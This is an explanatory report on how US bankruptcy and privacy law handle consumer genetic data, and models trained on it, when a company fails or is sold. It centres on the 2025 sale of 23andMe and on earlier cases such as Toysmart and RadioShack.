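# What happens to health and genetic data, and to AI models trained on it, when the company holding them fails or is sold

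## What these companies hold and what failure means

Direct-to-consumer genetic testing companies sell DNA tests by post. A customer sends back a tube of saliva, a laboratory reads parts of the DNA in it, and the company puts the results online, covering ancestry, inherited traits and the risk of certain diseases. Around 21% of Americans have taken such a test, according to WEDI's *Direct-to-Consumer Genetic/DNA Testing* (2025), a fact sheet from a health-data industry group. Some companies also do medical research with customers who agree to it, and drug companies pay for access to the results. Interest in genetic data is rising partly because the data is valuable for AI in drug development, according to Orrick's *Navigating Privacy Gaps and New Legal Requirements for Companies Processing Genetic Data* (2025), a law firm's briefing.

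All of this rests on an agreement between a customer and one company, which may later run out of money, merge, be sold or close. In the United States, whoever ends up with the data can then usually use it on the terms the customer first accepted, unless the new owner changes those terms. The best-known case is 23andMe, which went bankrupt in March 2025 and sold its data on more than 15 million people to a nonprofit that its founder had set up. *The precarious future of consumer genetic privacy* (Ram, Prince and colleagues, 2025) argues that it will not be the last such case and notes that companies had sold genetic data before 23andMe did.

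### What is in an account

Saliva samples are in some ways the most valuable thing 23andMe has, because a laboratory can analyze them again. Customers choose whether the company stores or destroys what is left of their sample. Under its *Research Consent Document*, 23andMe may later sequence the whole genome from a stored sample or study the microbes in it. In a letter in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Addendum to 23 and You* (2025), Natalie Ram, Anya Prince and other law professors add that saliva carries molecules associated with infections such as COVID-19 and with illnesses such as Crohn's disease. They also note that 23andMe had amended its policies to allow the sale of personal information in a bankruptcy, but that none of its documents dealt with a sale of the saliva itself.

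The company also holds a genotype file, which is in effect a very long table of positions in a customer's DNA and the letters found there. The laboratory normally makes it with a chip that checks a fixed set of positions where people's DNA commonly differs by one letter (single nucleotide polymorphisms, or SNPs), rather than by reading the whole genome. The newer of the two chips used in *GWAS of 89,283 individuals identifies genetic variants*, a 23andMe study of why some people are early risers, covered about a million positions. The company computes ancestry estimates and disease risks from the file, and these count as genetic data too.

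Researchers can do little with a genotype until they link it to facts about the person, which come mostly from surveys. Joseph Selsavage, then 23andMe's interim chief executive, told the US Senate that customers spend five to fifty minutes answering questions online (*Statement of Joseph Selsavage*, 2025). 23andMe's *Privacy Statement* (2023) lists disease conditions, ethnicity and family history among the things people report about themselves. The account also holds a name, an address, payment details and a log of how the customer uses the site. The log can be used in research too, because the research consent covers which genetic reports a person opens.

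23andMe also holds data on family links. Its DNA Relatives feature matches customers who share stretches of DNA and shows each of them the likely relationship. Medical records are the newest addition. 23andMe bought Lemonaid Health, a telehealth business, in 2021, and 23andMe's most expensive subscription added blood tests and consultations with clinicians. A separate notice covers the medical records from telehealth.

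### Why genetic data is a special case

People can't change their genome the way they can change a password, so a sale or leak of genetic data has no remedy. Bernstein, Kunkler and Contursi (2024), in *Somebody Spilled the Genes*, compare this to the case of Pay By Touch, a fingerprint-based banking services company that sold its customers' fingerprints when it went bankrupt in 2008. The Illinois legislature responded with a biometric data law that remains one of the strictest in the country.

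Genetic data also identifies the person it came from. Companies call records "de-identified" once they have removed names and contact details, but the DNA is still close to unique. Anyone who can compare it with another sample from the same person, or from a cousin, has a way to trace the record to a name. The law professors give this as a reason to protect de-identified records too.

Genetic data also describes a customer's relatives. One 23andMe customer in Selsavage's testimony, Andrew, learned that he carried a variant associated with blood clots. His father later collapsed with blood clots, and doctors confirmed that he carried the same variant. The outcome was good, but the company had held a strong clue to the father's health before he had any dealings with it. Police also use the DNA that relatives share. In investigative genetic genealogy, they compare DNA from a crime scene with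 consumer profiles, look for partial matches, and work through the family tree to a suspect. Guerrini and McGuire (2025) thought a buyer's position on this technique should interest the privacy ombudsman, the independent expert who advises a US bankruptcy court on a sale of personal data.

The law professors estimate that a database of 15 million people makes hundreds of millions of people, if not billions, indirectly identifiable. That is how many someone could trace with enough effort, and nobody has traced anything like that number. In the 2023 theft of 23andMe data, attackers got into 18,222 accounts with passwords stolen from other websites. Through the DNA Relatives feature, they then reached the details of almost 7 million more customers, or about 380 for each account, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation into a data breach at 23andMe*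 (2025), which it conducted with its British counterpart. Those customers had turned the feature on, but relatives who never bought a kit had no such choice. *Genetic Data Governance in Crisis* (2025) lists consent for relatives and for minors among the questions that remain open.

### One record on its way into a model

A customer who buys a kit and agrees to research opens an account and registers the barcode on the tube. The laboratory receives the barcode but not her name. Four to six weeks later, her results appear in her account.

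She can agree to research on a separate form, which an independent ethics board oversees. More than 80% of customers agree. In practice, 23andMe flags the accounts of those who do, and researchers may use the flagged records. A second, optional agreement allows 23andMe to share her individual record, without her name, with selected outside partners. If she doesn't sign it, partners get only summaries of results. Even if she refuses both, 23andMe may still use her data to improve its products. 23andMe's *How We Use Your Information* says this includes analyzing data to develop new products, which could include training a model.

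The company then removes her name and contact details from the research copy and stores them elsewhere. It has to keep some link between the two so that customers can withdraw from research and see in their accounts which publications they contributed to.

Now the record joins a training set. A common model in this field is the polygenic risk score, which adds up many small genetic effects:

S = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

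Here x is the number of copies of a variant (0, 1 or 2) that a person carries at a position, and β is the weight the model learned for that position. *Association between polygenic risk and survival in breast cancer patients* used 209 such scores, 206 of them built from the data of consenting 23andMe customers. Five of those 206 used penalised logistic regression, which looks for the weights that best separate people who have a condition from people who do not, and penalises large weights to limit the influence of chance patterns. The other 201 used imputed data, in which software estimates the variants at positions the chip did not read. Their method keeps the positions most closely associated with the condition, drops near-duplicates, repeats this with different cut-offs and combines the results.

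Training produces a list of numbers, the model weights, which has no row for our customer. The company can copy the list, sell it or apply it to people who were never 23andMe customers. In this case, the researchers had scores for breast cancer patients in an outside study. Some of these scores are weak. To be included, a score for a condition needed an AUROC of at least 0.55 on people held out of the training, which means that it ranked a random person with the condition above a random person without it at least 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Such a score may help to sort large groups, but an insurer or employer could learn very little from it about one person. The genotype file is much more revealing because it can show a single high-risk variant in a gene such as BRCA1.

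The last thing these companies hold is their products. 23andMe sold a premium subscription with more than 40 reports on disease risk from polygenic scores. Drug companies want the same kind of data for clues to how a disease works. *Multi-megabase scale genome interpretation with genetic language models* (2025), written mostly by staff at the drug company GSK, presents Phenformer, a model that processes DNA somewhat as a chatbot processes text. Its data came from UK Biobank, which lets researchers apply to use its volunteers' records. *The Privacy Risks of Direct-to-Consumer Genetic Testing* (Garner and Kim, 2019) reports that GSK also bought a $300 million stake in 23andMe in 2018, which let it use customers' genetic data to search for drugs.

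If a customer withdraws from research, 23andMe keeps her data out of new studies that start more than 30 days after her request, but finished studies don't change. If she deletes her account, the company discards her saliva sample, but it or its laboratory keeps her genetic data, date of birth and sex for as long as laboratory rules require. Neither step changes a model already trained on her data. Whether anyone could recover information about her from the model's weights is a separate technical question.

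These controls exist only while the data stays inside the company. *Benchmarking end-to-end genotype-to-phenotype prediction workflows across 80 openSNP phenotypes* (Muneeb, Ascher and colleagues, 2026) used genotype files that people had posted on the openSNP website. The study needed no ethics review because the data was already public.

### The ways a company can fail or change hands

Bankruptcy is a court procedure for dealing with debts. In the United States, companies mostly file under Chapter 7 or Chapter 11 of the federal Bankruptcy Code. In Chapter 7, a trustee takes over, sells what the company owns, and pays the creditors as far as the money goes, and the business ends. In Chapter 11, the company usually stays in charge and keeps operating while it works out a plan to pay its creditors, who may vote on it. Chapter 11 is officially called "reorganization", but it can also be a way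 to find a buyer, which is why 23andMe filed. The company usually does this through a section 363 sale, in which the court approves a sale of assets before there is a plan, or without one.

A creditor is anyone who is owed money by the company, or claims to be. The bankruptcy estate is everything the company owns when it files for bankruptcy. Under the definition in the U.S. Courts' *Bankruptcy Basics Glossary*, this includes property that someone else is holding, so saliva in a contractor's freezer and files on a rented server can be part of the estate. The trustee manages the estate mainly for the benefit of unsecured creditors, who have no claim on a particular piece of property. A customer is not a creditor just because her DNA is in the database, but she becomes one if she has a claim for money, for instance over a data breach.

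Ownership can change in bankruptcy or well before it, and the form matters.

| Event | What happens | Who has the data afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Asset sale | The company sells the data itself, perhaps with the brand, the laboratory and the software | The buyer, as a new legal owner |
| Equity sale | The owners sell their shares in the company | The same company, under new control |
| Merger | Two companies become one | The combined company |
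| Closure | The company stops trading and finds no buyer for the data | Possibly nobody: the company may destroy the data, or leave it on other people's servers |

In an asset sale, the data can go to the buyer while liability for past conduct stays with the seller. 23andMe's data went to the nonprofit, but California sued the old company, renamed Chrome Holding Co., in 2026 over the 2023 breach, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sues Chrome Holding Co., Formerly Known as 23andMe*. Many state laws require a customer's consent before a company transfers her genetic data to another, but an equity sale may not count as a transfer because only the shares change hands.

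### What the law covers

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the federal medical privacy law, generally does not protect the health information people give to apps and websites, although most Americans believe it does (Williams, 2025, *Concern Over Potential 23andMe Data Sale Highlights Weaknesses of State Privacy Laws*). Whether HIPAA applies depends on who holds the information. It binds "covered entities" (health plans, health care clearinghouses and most health care providers) and the "business associates" that handle patient data for them. Genetic test results count as health information under the Act, so a hospital has to protect them. A company that sells tests directly to the public is normally neither a covered entity nor a business associate, so HIPAA normally does not protect the same results when that company holds them. A telehealth arm with its own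 clinicians is more likely to be covered, since HIPAA regulates providers.

Other laws give partial protection. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act stops health insurers and employers from using genetic information against people, but it does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. The law professors found only one state, Florida, that bars all three kinds of insurer from considering this information. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive conduct, but customers cannot bring such cases themselves. The commission brought a case against the testing company Vitagene, in part for changing its privacy policy retroactively without telling customers directly. At least 11 states, by WEDI's count, have genetic privacy laws that give people rights to access and delete their data. These laws generally apply to companies that sell tests to consumers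 or handle the data that consumers give them, and the professors warn that the laws might not cover a different kind of buyer.

For many customers, the main protection is the company's own privacy policy. 23andMe's policy would still apply after a sale, but it let the company, and therefore its successor, change it. Bernstein and colleagues note that WhatsApp promised to keep its privacy protections when Facebook bought it, but began sharing users' phone numbers with Facebook two years later.

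Three arrangements are meant to give people more control over their data. With broad consent, a person agrees once, at the start, to kinds of future research that nobody has yet specified. With dynamic consent, researchers can ask people again through a website or app, where people can also change their choices. A data trust gives independent trustees control over access to the data, and the trustees owe duties to the people the data describes or to a stated purpose.

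## How American bankruptcy law sells, keeps or discards personal data

The US Bankruptcy Code has one rule specifically for customers' personal data. Congress added it in 2005, after a failed online toy shop tried to sell a database that included children's names and birthdays. The rule covers fewer sales than its sponsors suggested. Where it doesn't apply, datasets fall under the same provisions as other property, such as warehouses.

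### Into the estate

Under section 541, a company's data becomes part of the bankruptcy estate as soon as the company files. This happens even if a contract or state law bans transferring the data, because section 541(c) overrides such bans at this stage.

Selling the data is harder, because no equally broad provision overrides restrictions on a sale. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri explained this in *In re 23andMe Holding Co* (2025), when it held that a bankrupt seller must still obey state privacy laws. One exception, section 363(l), lets a seller ignore terms that take property away from a company because it is insolvent or has filed for bankruptcy. A privacy policy clause under which a company lost its rights in customers' data on the day it went bankrupt would therefore probably fail. A flat promise never to sell doesn't depend on insolvency, and the Code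 deals with it separately.

The court should learn about the data early, because one standard form asks the company whether it collects personally identifiable information and has a privacy policy about it, and another asks for customer lists. But companies and their lawyers often fill in these forms inaccurately, according to *Privacy Theater in the Bankruptcy Courts* (2023) by Christopher Bradley, then a law professor and now a bankruptcy judge. A request to sell the company's assets may also lump the data in with "general intangibles", where a busy official can easily miss it.

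### Toysmart and the qualified buyer

Toysmart.com, which sold educational toys, collected names, addresses, shopping preferences and family profiles. From September 1999 it promised never to share them with third parties. It went out of business in May 2000 and advertised the database in the Wall Street Journal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toysmart to Destroy Data, Be Paid*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued in July, arguing that the company had deceived its customers, and settled within two weeks.

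The FTC's announcement of the settlement set out what became the "qualified buyer" standard. Toysmart could sell the customer data only together with the whole website, and only to a company in a related market. The buyer had to become Toysmart's successor for the customer information and accept its privacy policy. It could use data already collected in new ways only if customers actively agreed. If the court did not approve such a sale or a reorganization plan within a year, Toysmart had to delete the data.

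Jessica Rich (2015), then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, later explained the reasoning in a letter. A buyer like this is in effect a new owner of the same business, while the highest bidder in an open auction may have no reputation to protect with these customers.

The commission approved the settlement by three votes to two. Sheila Anthony, who voted against it, thought a buyer's similar line of business was a poor substitute for asking the customers. Orson Swindle, the other dissenter, would not have allowed any sale, because "'never' really means never". Mozelle Thompson voted in favor but still urged any buyer to let customers opt out.

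More than 40 states also objected to the settlement, and the bankruptcy court declined to approve it until it knew whether there was a buyer. Although the case gave American law its standard for selling personal data, no buyer came forward for the 250,000 names. Early in 2001, a subsidiary of Disney, Toysmart's majority owner, agreed to pay Toysmart $50,000, and Toysmart agreed to destroy its records.

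### The privacy-policy test

Senators Patrick Leahy and Orrin Hatch wrote the amendment that Congress passed in 2005 as part of a larger bankruptcy law. Leahy told the Senate that it was meant to "prevent future cases like Toysmart.com".

It works by adding a condition to section 363(b)(1), which lets a trustee (or, in most Chapter 11 cases, the company itself) sell property outside the ordinary course of business after notice and a hearing. The condition applies if the company has told customers that it will not transfer their personally identifiable information to outsiders, and if that policy is in effect on the day it files. The company may then sell the information only if one of two things is true:

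- **Branch A:** the sale is consistent with the policy.
- **Branch B:** the court approves the sale after the appointment of a privacy ombudsman. The court must consider the circumstances and conditions of the sale, and must find that nobody has shown that it would violate other law.

Branch B lets a company break a promise never to sell personal data if it follows this procedure. The wording also puts the burden on objectors to show that the sale is illegal. One ombudsman thought the court had to consider the sale's legality only if somebody raised it.

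Branch A gives companies a reason to write loose privacy policies. Amazon revised its policy within two weeks of the Toysmart court's refusal, apparently in response to it. Bradley cites a 2015 New York Times count in which 85 of 99 websites said they might transfer users' information in a merger, bankruptcy, asset sale or similar deal. A company with such a clause can usually sell that information without an ombudsman.

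A company may be able to add a clause permitting data transfers just before filing, since the Bankruptcy Code refers to the privacy policy in effect on that day. Bradley calls this "an invitation for mischief". Some ombudsmen have resisted it. In the 2009 General Motors bankruptcy, the ombudsman applied older policies because the company had added permission to transfer data only the month before. Most courts use the policy in effect at filing, as the Missouri court did in 23andMe's case. It reasoned that the damage would be limited because state law would still apply and a judge could appoint an ombudsman anyway.

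The test does not apply to two kinds of sale. One is a sale in the ordinary course of business, which could include the regular deals of a company that already makes money from its data. The other is a sale under a Chapter 11 plan. Bradley found no case in which a court had appointed an ombudsman for a plan, although the casino company Caesars sold information on millions of customers in a bankruptcy that used a plan. A plan must be lawful and proposed in good faith, but customers who are not creditors cannot vote on it.

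### Which data counts

Even a strict policy triggers the test only for "personally identifiable information", which section 101(41A) defines in two parts. The first covers a short list of details, including names, home and email addresses, phone numbers and credit card numbers, if the individual gave them to the company to get a product or service for personal, family or household use. The second adds information linked to one of those details, such as a birth date, or anything else about an identified person that would lead to someone contacting or identifying them.

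Genetic data isn't on either list, though a Senate bill, the Don't Sell My DNA Act, would add it. A genotype file stored with a customer's name probably qualifies under the second step. In 23andMe's case, the court said that the electronic data "certainly qualifies", and nobody argued for treating the saliva samples differently. De-identified research data is much harder to fit into the definition, which starts from a name or contact detail. A research copy has neither, even though it may still be traceable. Bradley similarly criticizes the definition for leaving out usernames, location and browsing data, which can also identify people.

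The definition also leaves out information that the company got from someone other than the customer. If a company buys customer records in a bankruptcy and later goes bankrupt itself, the Code may no longer treat those records as personally identifiable information, because the customers never gave anything to that company.

### What the ombudsman does

When a sale needs an ombudsman, section 332 has the court order the U.S. Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, to appoint one disinterested person at least seven days before the hearing. The ombudsman's report may cover four subjects:

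- the company's privacy policy;
- how much privacy consumers would lose or gain from the sale;
- what the sale would cost consumers or bring them;
- alternatives that would reduce the harm.

These subjects do not include the price creditors would get, though the ombudsman may discuss it. The judge does not have to follow the report, and the estate pays the ombudsman's fees.

The Code is also vague about whose interests the privacy ombudsman represents. If a hospital or other health care business goes bankrupt, section 333 provides for a patient care ombudsman who represents the patients' interests. Section 332 has no similar provision for consumers. Bradley found that privacy ombudsmen mostly act as mediators, weighing privacy against the benefits of a sale. This tends to favor the sale, since the company, its lenders and the buyer all want it and customers seldom take part.

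### Free of claims, and hard to undo

Section 363(f) allows a sale "free and clear" of other people's interests in the property. The seller has to meet only one of five conditions for each interest:

- other law permits such a sale;
- the holder of the interest consents;
- the interest is a lien and the price exceeds the total value of the liens;
- there is a genuine dispute over the interest;
- a court could make the holder accept money instead.

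Lenders' liens then usually attach to the money from the sale. This provision also usually leaves claims over an old data breach with the seller. Section 365(n) separately gives some protection to companies that license intellectual property from the bankrupt company.

After a clean sale in this sense, the buyer's own conduct is still subject to state privacy law and FTC enforcement, and the buyer must keep any promises in the purchase agreement or the court's order. How far the old privacy policy still binds the buyer therefore depends heavily on the wording of those two documents.

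Under section 363(m), a sale to a buyer who acted in good faith stands even if someone successfully appeals its approval, unless a court had put the sale on hold. In 2023, the Supreme Court held in MOAC Mall Holdings v. Transform Holdco that the section doesn't take away a court's power to hear such an appeal, but the protection for the buyer remains. An objector therefore has to get a stay before the deal closes, which may leave only days. This matters even more for data than for a building, because by the time an appeals court rules, the buyer may have copied the records, combined them with its own or trained a model on them.

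### RadioShack

The electronics chain RadioShack went bankrupt in 2015 with information on more than 117 million customers. Signs in its shops read "We Do Not Sell Our Mailing List", and its website promised not to sell or rent personally identifiable information to anyone at any time. Congress had written the 2005 amendment for this situation, and the U.S. Trustee appointed Elise Frejka as ombudsman on March 12.

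Texas, Tennessee, Oregon and Pennsylvania objected to any sale of the data. Frejka told the judge that the sale then under way did not include it, according to Fortune's *Shoppers personal info not part of RadioShack sale* (2015). RadioShack then auctioned its brand and other intellectual property, along with customer data. General Wireless, an affiliate of the hedge fund Standard General, won the auction on May 11, according to a case summary from the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI). The price was $26.2 million.

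Five days later, Rich wrote to Frejka and proposed the Toysmart conditions. RadioShack would not sell the data on its own, and the buyer would have to be in substantially the same business, accept RadioShack's policies, and get customers' active consent to any material change to them. Alternatively, RadioShack could ask every customer for permission and delete the records of those who did not give it.

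The states negotiated narrower terms. The buyer got only email addresses from the previous two years and 7 of the 170 fields of other customer data, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *RadioShack bankruptcy court approves sale of personal information collected by debtor* (2015). These terms protected customers better than the Toysmart conditions alone, which would have let the buyer take all 170 fields if it promised to handle them carefully.

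RadioShack is a poor guide to ordinary cases, however, because the company had made an unusually clear promise and state attorneys general put pressure on it. A week after Frejka's appointment, an Arizona court refused the U.S. Trustee's request for an ombudsman in the bankruptcy of SkyMall, the in-flight shopping catalog.

### How often the rule protects anyone

Bradley's study is the main evidence on how the rule works in practice. His team searched court records from 2005 to mid-2020 and found 141 cases with an ombudsman, a written report and consumer data for sale. Companies file thousands of Chapter 11 cases every year, but nobody knows how many involve a sale of personal data.

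The median ombudsman spent about 30 hours on a case and charged $13,876, and the median report was 15 pages long. In 28 cases, the first report came less than seven days after the appointment. Thirty-three people did all the work, and the seven busiest did two-thirds of it. Ombudsmen often copied long passages from earlier reports, sometimes including the typing errors. One passage about privacy policies appeared in reports by three ombudsmen over six years. Bradley doesn't object to the copying, which saves the estate money, but he concludes that most of the work requires no special expertise.

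He also looked at how companies avoid an ombudsman. In 80 cases, he found that lawyers had inserted standard wording stating that no ombudsman was necessary. Similar wording even appeared in the sale of some oil and gas properties. Some companies promise extra protections in the sale documents. In three cases, a company hired someone before the sale who often serves as an ombudsman to write a statement that the court did not need to appoint one. Bradley found no case in which such efforts failed.

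Bradley calls the system "privacy theater", meaning that it makes people feel protected without doing much to protect them. His evidence partly supports this, showing that companies can easily avoid an ombudsman and that the reports are formulaic. It doesn't show how much the reports change the outcome, because many buyers may have met the qualified-buyer standard from the start. Bradley acknowledges this, and his more positive companion article, *Privacy for Sale* (Bradley, 2023), finds that the reports impose significant limits on companies selling private data.

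John Loughnane, a working ombudsman, replied in *Are Consumer Privacy Ombudsmen Theatrical Performers?* (2024) by describing his work on the 2023 bankruptcy of Vantage Travel, a tour company that had served more than 500,000 people. He recommended that the company leave credit card details, bank payment information and passport numbers out of the sale, and that customers be able to have their data deleted. The bidders agreed, and the court included his recommendations in its order. He also spent much of his time answering worried customers, which a study of written reports would miss.

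Bradley suggests replacing ombudsmen with government lawyers, or having the seller prove to the judge that it has complied with the law. Loughnane doubts that the agencies have enough staff, and asks who would challenge the seller's evidence. I think his second point is stronger, because it applies to any reform that relies on the company's own account. But Loughnane's evidence is a single case, in which the company itself asked for an ombudsman.

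*Data Privacy in Bankruptcy* (2025), a student note in the Harvard Law Review, accepts most of Bradley's criticism but argues for strengthening the ombudsman's role. Its example is Celsius, a cryptocurrency lender that went bankrupt in 2022 with financial data on about 600,000 customers. Celsius argued that it needed no ombudsman because the sale complied with its policy. The judge appointed one anyway, and the ombudsman's 86-page report recommended leaving certain inactive accounts out of the sale. The note recommends that judges and the U.S. Trustee do this more often, which they can do without a change in the law.

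### Invitae: genetic data with nobody asking

Invitae, a company that tested people for inherited diseases, went bankrupt in 2024 and sold its business in a section 363 sale. Nobody objected on privacy grounds or asked for an ombudsman. The Missouri court said in a footnote that this was the only earlier section 363 sale of genetic data it knew of.

The sale may have been quiet for a good reason. Invitae's tests mostly went through doctors, so HIPAA protected the results. The buyer, Labcorp, is one of the country's largest medical laboratories and must follow the same law. But a company with the same kind of data could have sold it to a less suitable buyer with as little scrutiny, unless a state, the U.S. Trustee or the judge had stepped in.

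### When nobody buys

The Bankruptcy Code has no general rule that a company must delete personal data if there is no buyer. Toysmart destroyed its records because regulators had fought the sale and a Disney subsidiary paid for the destruction. In the Mulligan Mint bankruptcy, the Texas attorney general had to ask the court in 2014 to make the trustee destroy consumer data at the end of the case. Bradley notes that ombudsmen are generally reluctant to propose destruction.

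Without such an order, the trustee is likely to use section 554, which allows a trustee to abandon property that is a burden to the estate or worth too little to keep, after notice and a hearing. Abandoned property normally goes back to the company. If the company is an empty shell, this can leave data on a rented server with no staff to secure it and nobody paying the bill. When the case closes, any property that the company listed in its court papers but nobody dealt with also goes back automatically. Property that the company never listed stays in the estate indefinitely, with nobody managing it.

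The Supreme Court set one limit on abandonment in Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection (1986), a case about toxic waste. It held that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of laws reasonably designed to protect public health or safety from identified hazards. It is uncertain whether this limit covers a database. It might more easily cover a freezer of biological samples, but the hazard would have to be physical, and saliva poses little physical danger.

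Section 351 has a much more careful procedure for patient records. It applies when a health care business goes bankrupt and the trustee can't afford to store the records as the law requires:

1. The trustee publishes a newspaper notice that patients and insurers have 365 days to claim the records.
2. During the first 180 days, the trustee also tries to notify each patient and the appropriate insurer by mail.
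3. After the 365 days, the trustee asks the appropriate federal agencies to take any unclaimed records. No agency has to accept them.
4. The trustee destroys whatever is left, by shredding or burning paper and by making electronic records impossible to retrieve.

This would be a reasonable model for genetic data, but it probably doesn't apply to most companies that sell DNA tests to the public. The Code defines a health care business as one that mainly offers diagnosis or treatment, along with surgical, drug, psychiatric or obstetric care. A company that sells ancestry and health reports by post does not fit that definition well. The section also covers records, and it is unclear whether a saliva sample counts as one.

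None of these rules apply if a company closes without filing for bankruptcy, and what happens to the data then varies widely. Arivale, a Seattle company that combined genetic and blood tests with health coaching, shut down in 2019. Scientists at the Institute for Systems Biology, a research center that shared a founder with Arivale, kept publishing studies of its customers' de-identified data. In 2024, customers of Atlas Biomed, a London testing company, found that they could no longer open their results or reach anyone at the firm to ask where their data was.

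The volunteers who ran openSNP, the public genotype website, deleted everything when they closed it in 2025. This was probably the most protective option they had, but it could not remove copies that other people had already downloaded. The study of openSNP data by Muneeb and colleagues was published in 2026.

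## The 23andMe sale, 2025 to 2026

Seven bidders competed for 23andMe, and the price rose almost sixfold between the opening offer and the last one. TTAM Research Institute won. It is a nonprofit that 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki created soon after the company filed for bankruptcy, and its name refers to "twenty-three and me" (Michigan Public, 2025). Judge Brian Walsh approved the sale on June 27, 2025. His *Memorandum Opinion* for the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri was the first ruling to work out in detail whether a bankrupt company needs new consent from its customers to sell their genetic data.

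### From the breach to the filing

The 2023 data breach did much of the damage to 23andMe. Attackers logged in with passwords stolen years earlier from MyHeritage, a 23andMe partner, according to the Maryland Attorney General's office in *Attorney General Brown Announces Multistate Settlement of Bankruptcy Claims Against 23andMe* (2026). 23andMe learned of the breach months after the stolen data had become public. It first declined responsibility, then blamed customers for mishandling their passwords. State investigators concluded that the company had not required a second login step, checked passwords against lists of stolen ones or properly investigated a massive spike in login attempts. A coding error in the DNA Relatives feature let the breach spread to millions of other customers, according to lawyers at Willkie in *California sues 23andMe for cybersecurity deficiencies linked to 2023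 data breach* (2026).

Meanwhile Wojcicki, then chief executive, was considering taking the company private. In March 2024 the board formed a special committee to look at her proposals and the alternatives. Its members resigned from the board that September, and new independent directors took over the work in October. They received several offers for all or part of the company and judged none of them workable.

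On March 23, 2025, 23andMe filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy. It cited inflation and growing competition, but Walsh thought legal action over the breach was perhaps the biggest strain on its finances. The breach also made customers and former customers the main creditors. Apart from some insurance, the only obvious way to pay them was to sell the business, which still held their data.

### The auction

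The auction began on May 14 and lasted three days. Regeneron, a drug company, won it, with TTAM as the backup bidder. TTAM made further offers after the auction closed. Regeneron objected to 23andMe considering them, but the two sides agreed on a final round that would start at TTAM's new price. Regeneron did not raise its bid.

| Stage | Bid | Per customer, at 13 million customers |
|---|---|---|
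| Opening bid, May 14 | $52 million | $4 |
| TTAM, backup bid in the auction | $146 million | $11 |
| Regeneron, winning bid in the auction | $256 million | $20 |
| TTAM, final round, June 13 | $305 million | $23 |

The $23 is the most TTAM could have paid per customer for the data, because the price also covered the brand, the testing and research businesses and the telehealth service, Lemonaid. *The States' Objection to the Debtors' Proposed Sale of Customers' Assets* (2025) quotes the purchase agreement's counts of customers by what they had agreed to. As of May 3, about 10.4 million had let the company store their saliva, and 8.9 million of those had also agreed to research. About 4.7 million had agreed to both, had allowed 23andMe to share their individual records, and had completed its main health survey. Divided among that last group alone, the price is about $65 each. A drug researcher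 would value these customers most, because their records combine DNA, health history and permission.

Customers could leave before the sale by deleting their accounts, and about 1.9 million did so between the filing and the hearing in June. That was about 13% of roughly 15 million customers, and 13 million remained. Others may have wanted to leave but failed to do so. Walsh listed customers who had lost their login details, ignored their email or died.

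### What the ombudsman found

23andMe first asked Walsh to rule that the case needed no privacy ombudsman, and he declined. The company then proposed an independent customer data representative, but it dropped the idea and agreed to an ombudsman in late April (Guerrini and McGuire, *The 23andMe Bankruptcy*, 2025). The U.S. Trustee appointed Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis. He filed his report on June 11, two days before the final round of bidding. It was more than 200 pages long, compared with a median of 15 in Bradley's sample of earlier cases.

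Richards had to assess whether the sale complied with 23andMe's privacy policies, but he could not reach a firm conclusion. Every version of the Privacy Statement since 2007 had warned customers that their information might be transferred in a sale of the company's assets, though the statement did not use the word "bankruptcy" until 2022. Elsewhere on its website, 23andMe kept telling customers that they controlled their genetic data and that it would protect their privacy. Richards thought it "highly unlikely" that a typical customer had understood what the statement allowed. The company had updated the statement 22 times, and many customers rarely logged in. He therefore argued that the policy in force for each customer could depend on when they had signed up, and that it included the website's promises.

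He was also unsure whether the sale would be legal. State genetic privacy laws were the main obstacle, since many require a customer's express consent to a transfer. He also thought a sale that broke the company's promises might count as deceptive or unfair under the FTC Act and similar state laws. General state privacy laws worried him less because they make allowances for bankruptcy. He accepted that the research had benefits, but concluded that without consent the likely harm to customers outweighed them.

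The Record's *23andMe privacy ombudsman recommends company obtains consent for sale of customer data* adds that he drew partly on messages from worried customers. He offered the court three ways of dealing with consent:

1. 23andMe asks each customer for separate, express consent before it transfers that customer's data, even if the law does not require this.
2. The buyer takes control of all the data, but may not use a customer's data until that customer agrees.
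3. 23andMe tells every customer about the sale and about the right to delete their data.

Richards called the first option optimal for privacy and the third much weaker. Customers got something close to the third. 23andMe began notifying current and former customers on June 11 and agreed to email current customers again at least two days before the sale closed.

He also proposed rules for customers who had died, such as letting next of kin delete their data and ending their research consent unless they had chosen to donate their data to science. Walsh encouraged TTAM to adopt these rules but did not require it to, because he did not have enough evidence about the company's existing practice. Walsh left a further recommendation, a duty to act in customers' best interests, to legislators.

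*23andMe Bankruptcy*, by lawyers at Loeb & Loeb, called Richards's report "a conclusion searching for supporting facts". In their view, Richards never explained why a customer who accepted a sale in a merger would object to one in bankruptcy, or why a buyer that kept every promise would be breaking the policy. Walsh agreed on the first point, seeing no important difference between a "sale of assets" and a sale of assets in bankruptcy. Richards's claim that customers did not understand the policy is harder to dismiss, since 23andMe made them tick a box but never required them to open the documents. Walsh did not dispute this claim, but held that section 363(b)(1), the Bankruptcy Code's privacy rule, refers to the formal policy in force on the day of filing, regardless of what customers had read.

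Until December 2022, 23andMe's notice for Californians stated in bold type that it did not sell their personal information. California argued that the later wording was unlawful and therefore void, so the old promise still applied. Walsh replied that an unlawful policy is still a policy, just as a building firm that illegally hires only men still has a policy of doing so. He read the Code as probably not requiring an ombudsman, though he said he might well have appointed one anyway.

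### The states, the FTC and the company's expert

More than 30 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale at first. Twenty-seven of those states and the District signed a joint objection on June 9, when Regeneron was still the winning bidder. The attorneys general opposed any sale unless 23andMe first got each customer's express, informed consent.

The states' broadest argument was that people have a common-law right to control their saliva, their DNA data and the personal information linked to it, even if no state statute grants it. A bankruptcy estate gets only what the company had, so if 23andMe never had the right to transfer this data without consent, bankruptcy could not create that right. The states filed a separate suit asking the court to declare who owned the data.

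In their objection, the states also argued that being able to delete an account did not adequately protect customers. Many did not know that they could do so or that the company was auctioning their data, and a buyer could later remove the option. Some state laws went further than most privacy rules. In Florida, for example, selling or transferring another person's DNA sample or results without express consent can be a felony.

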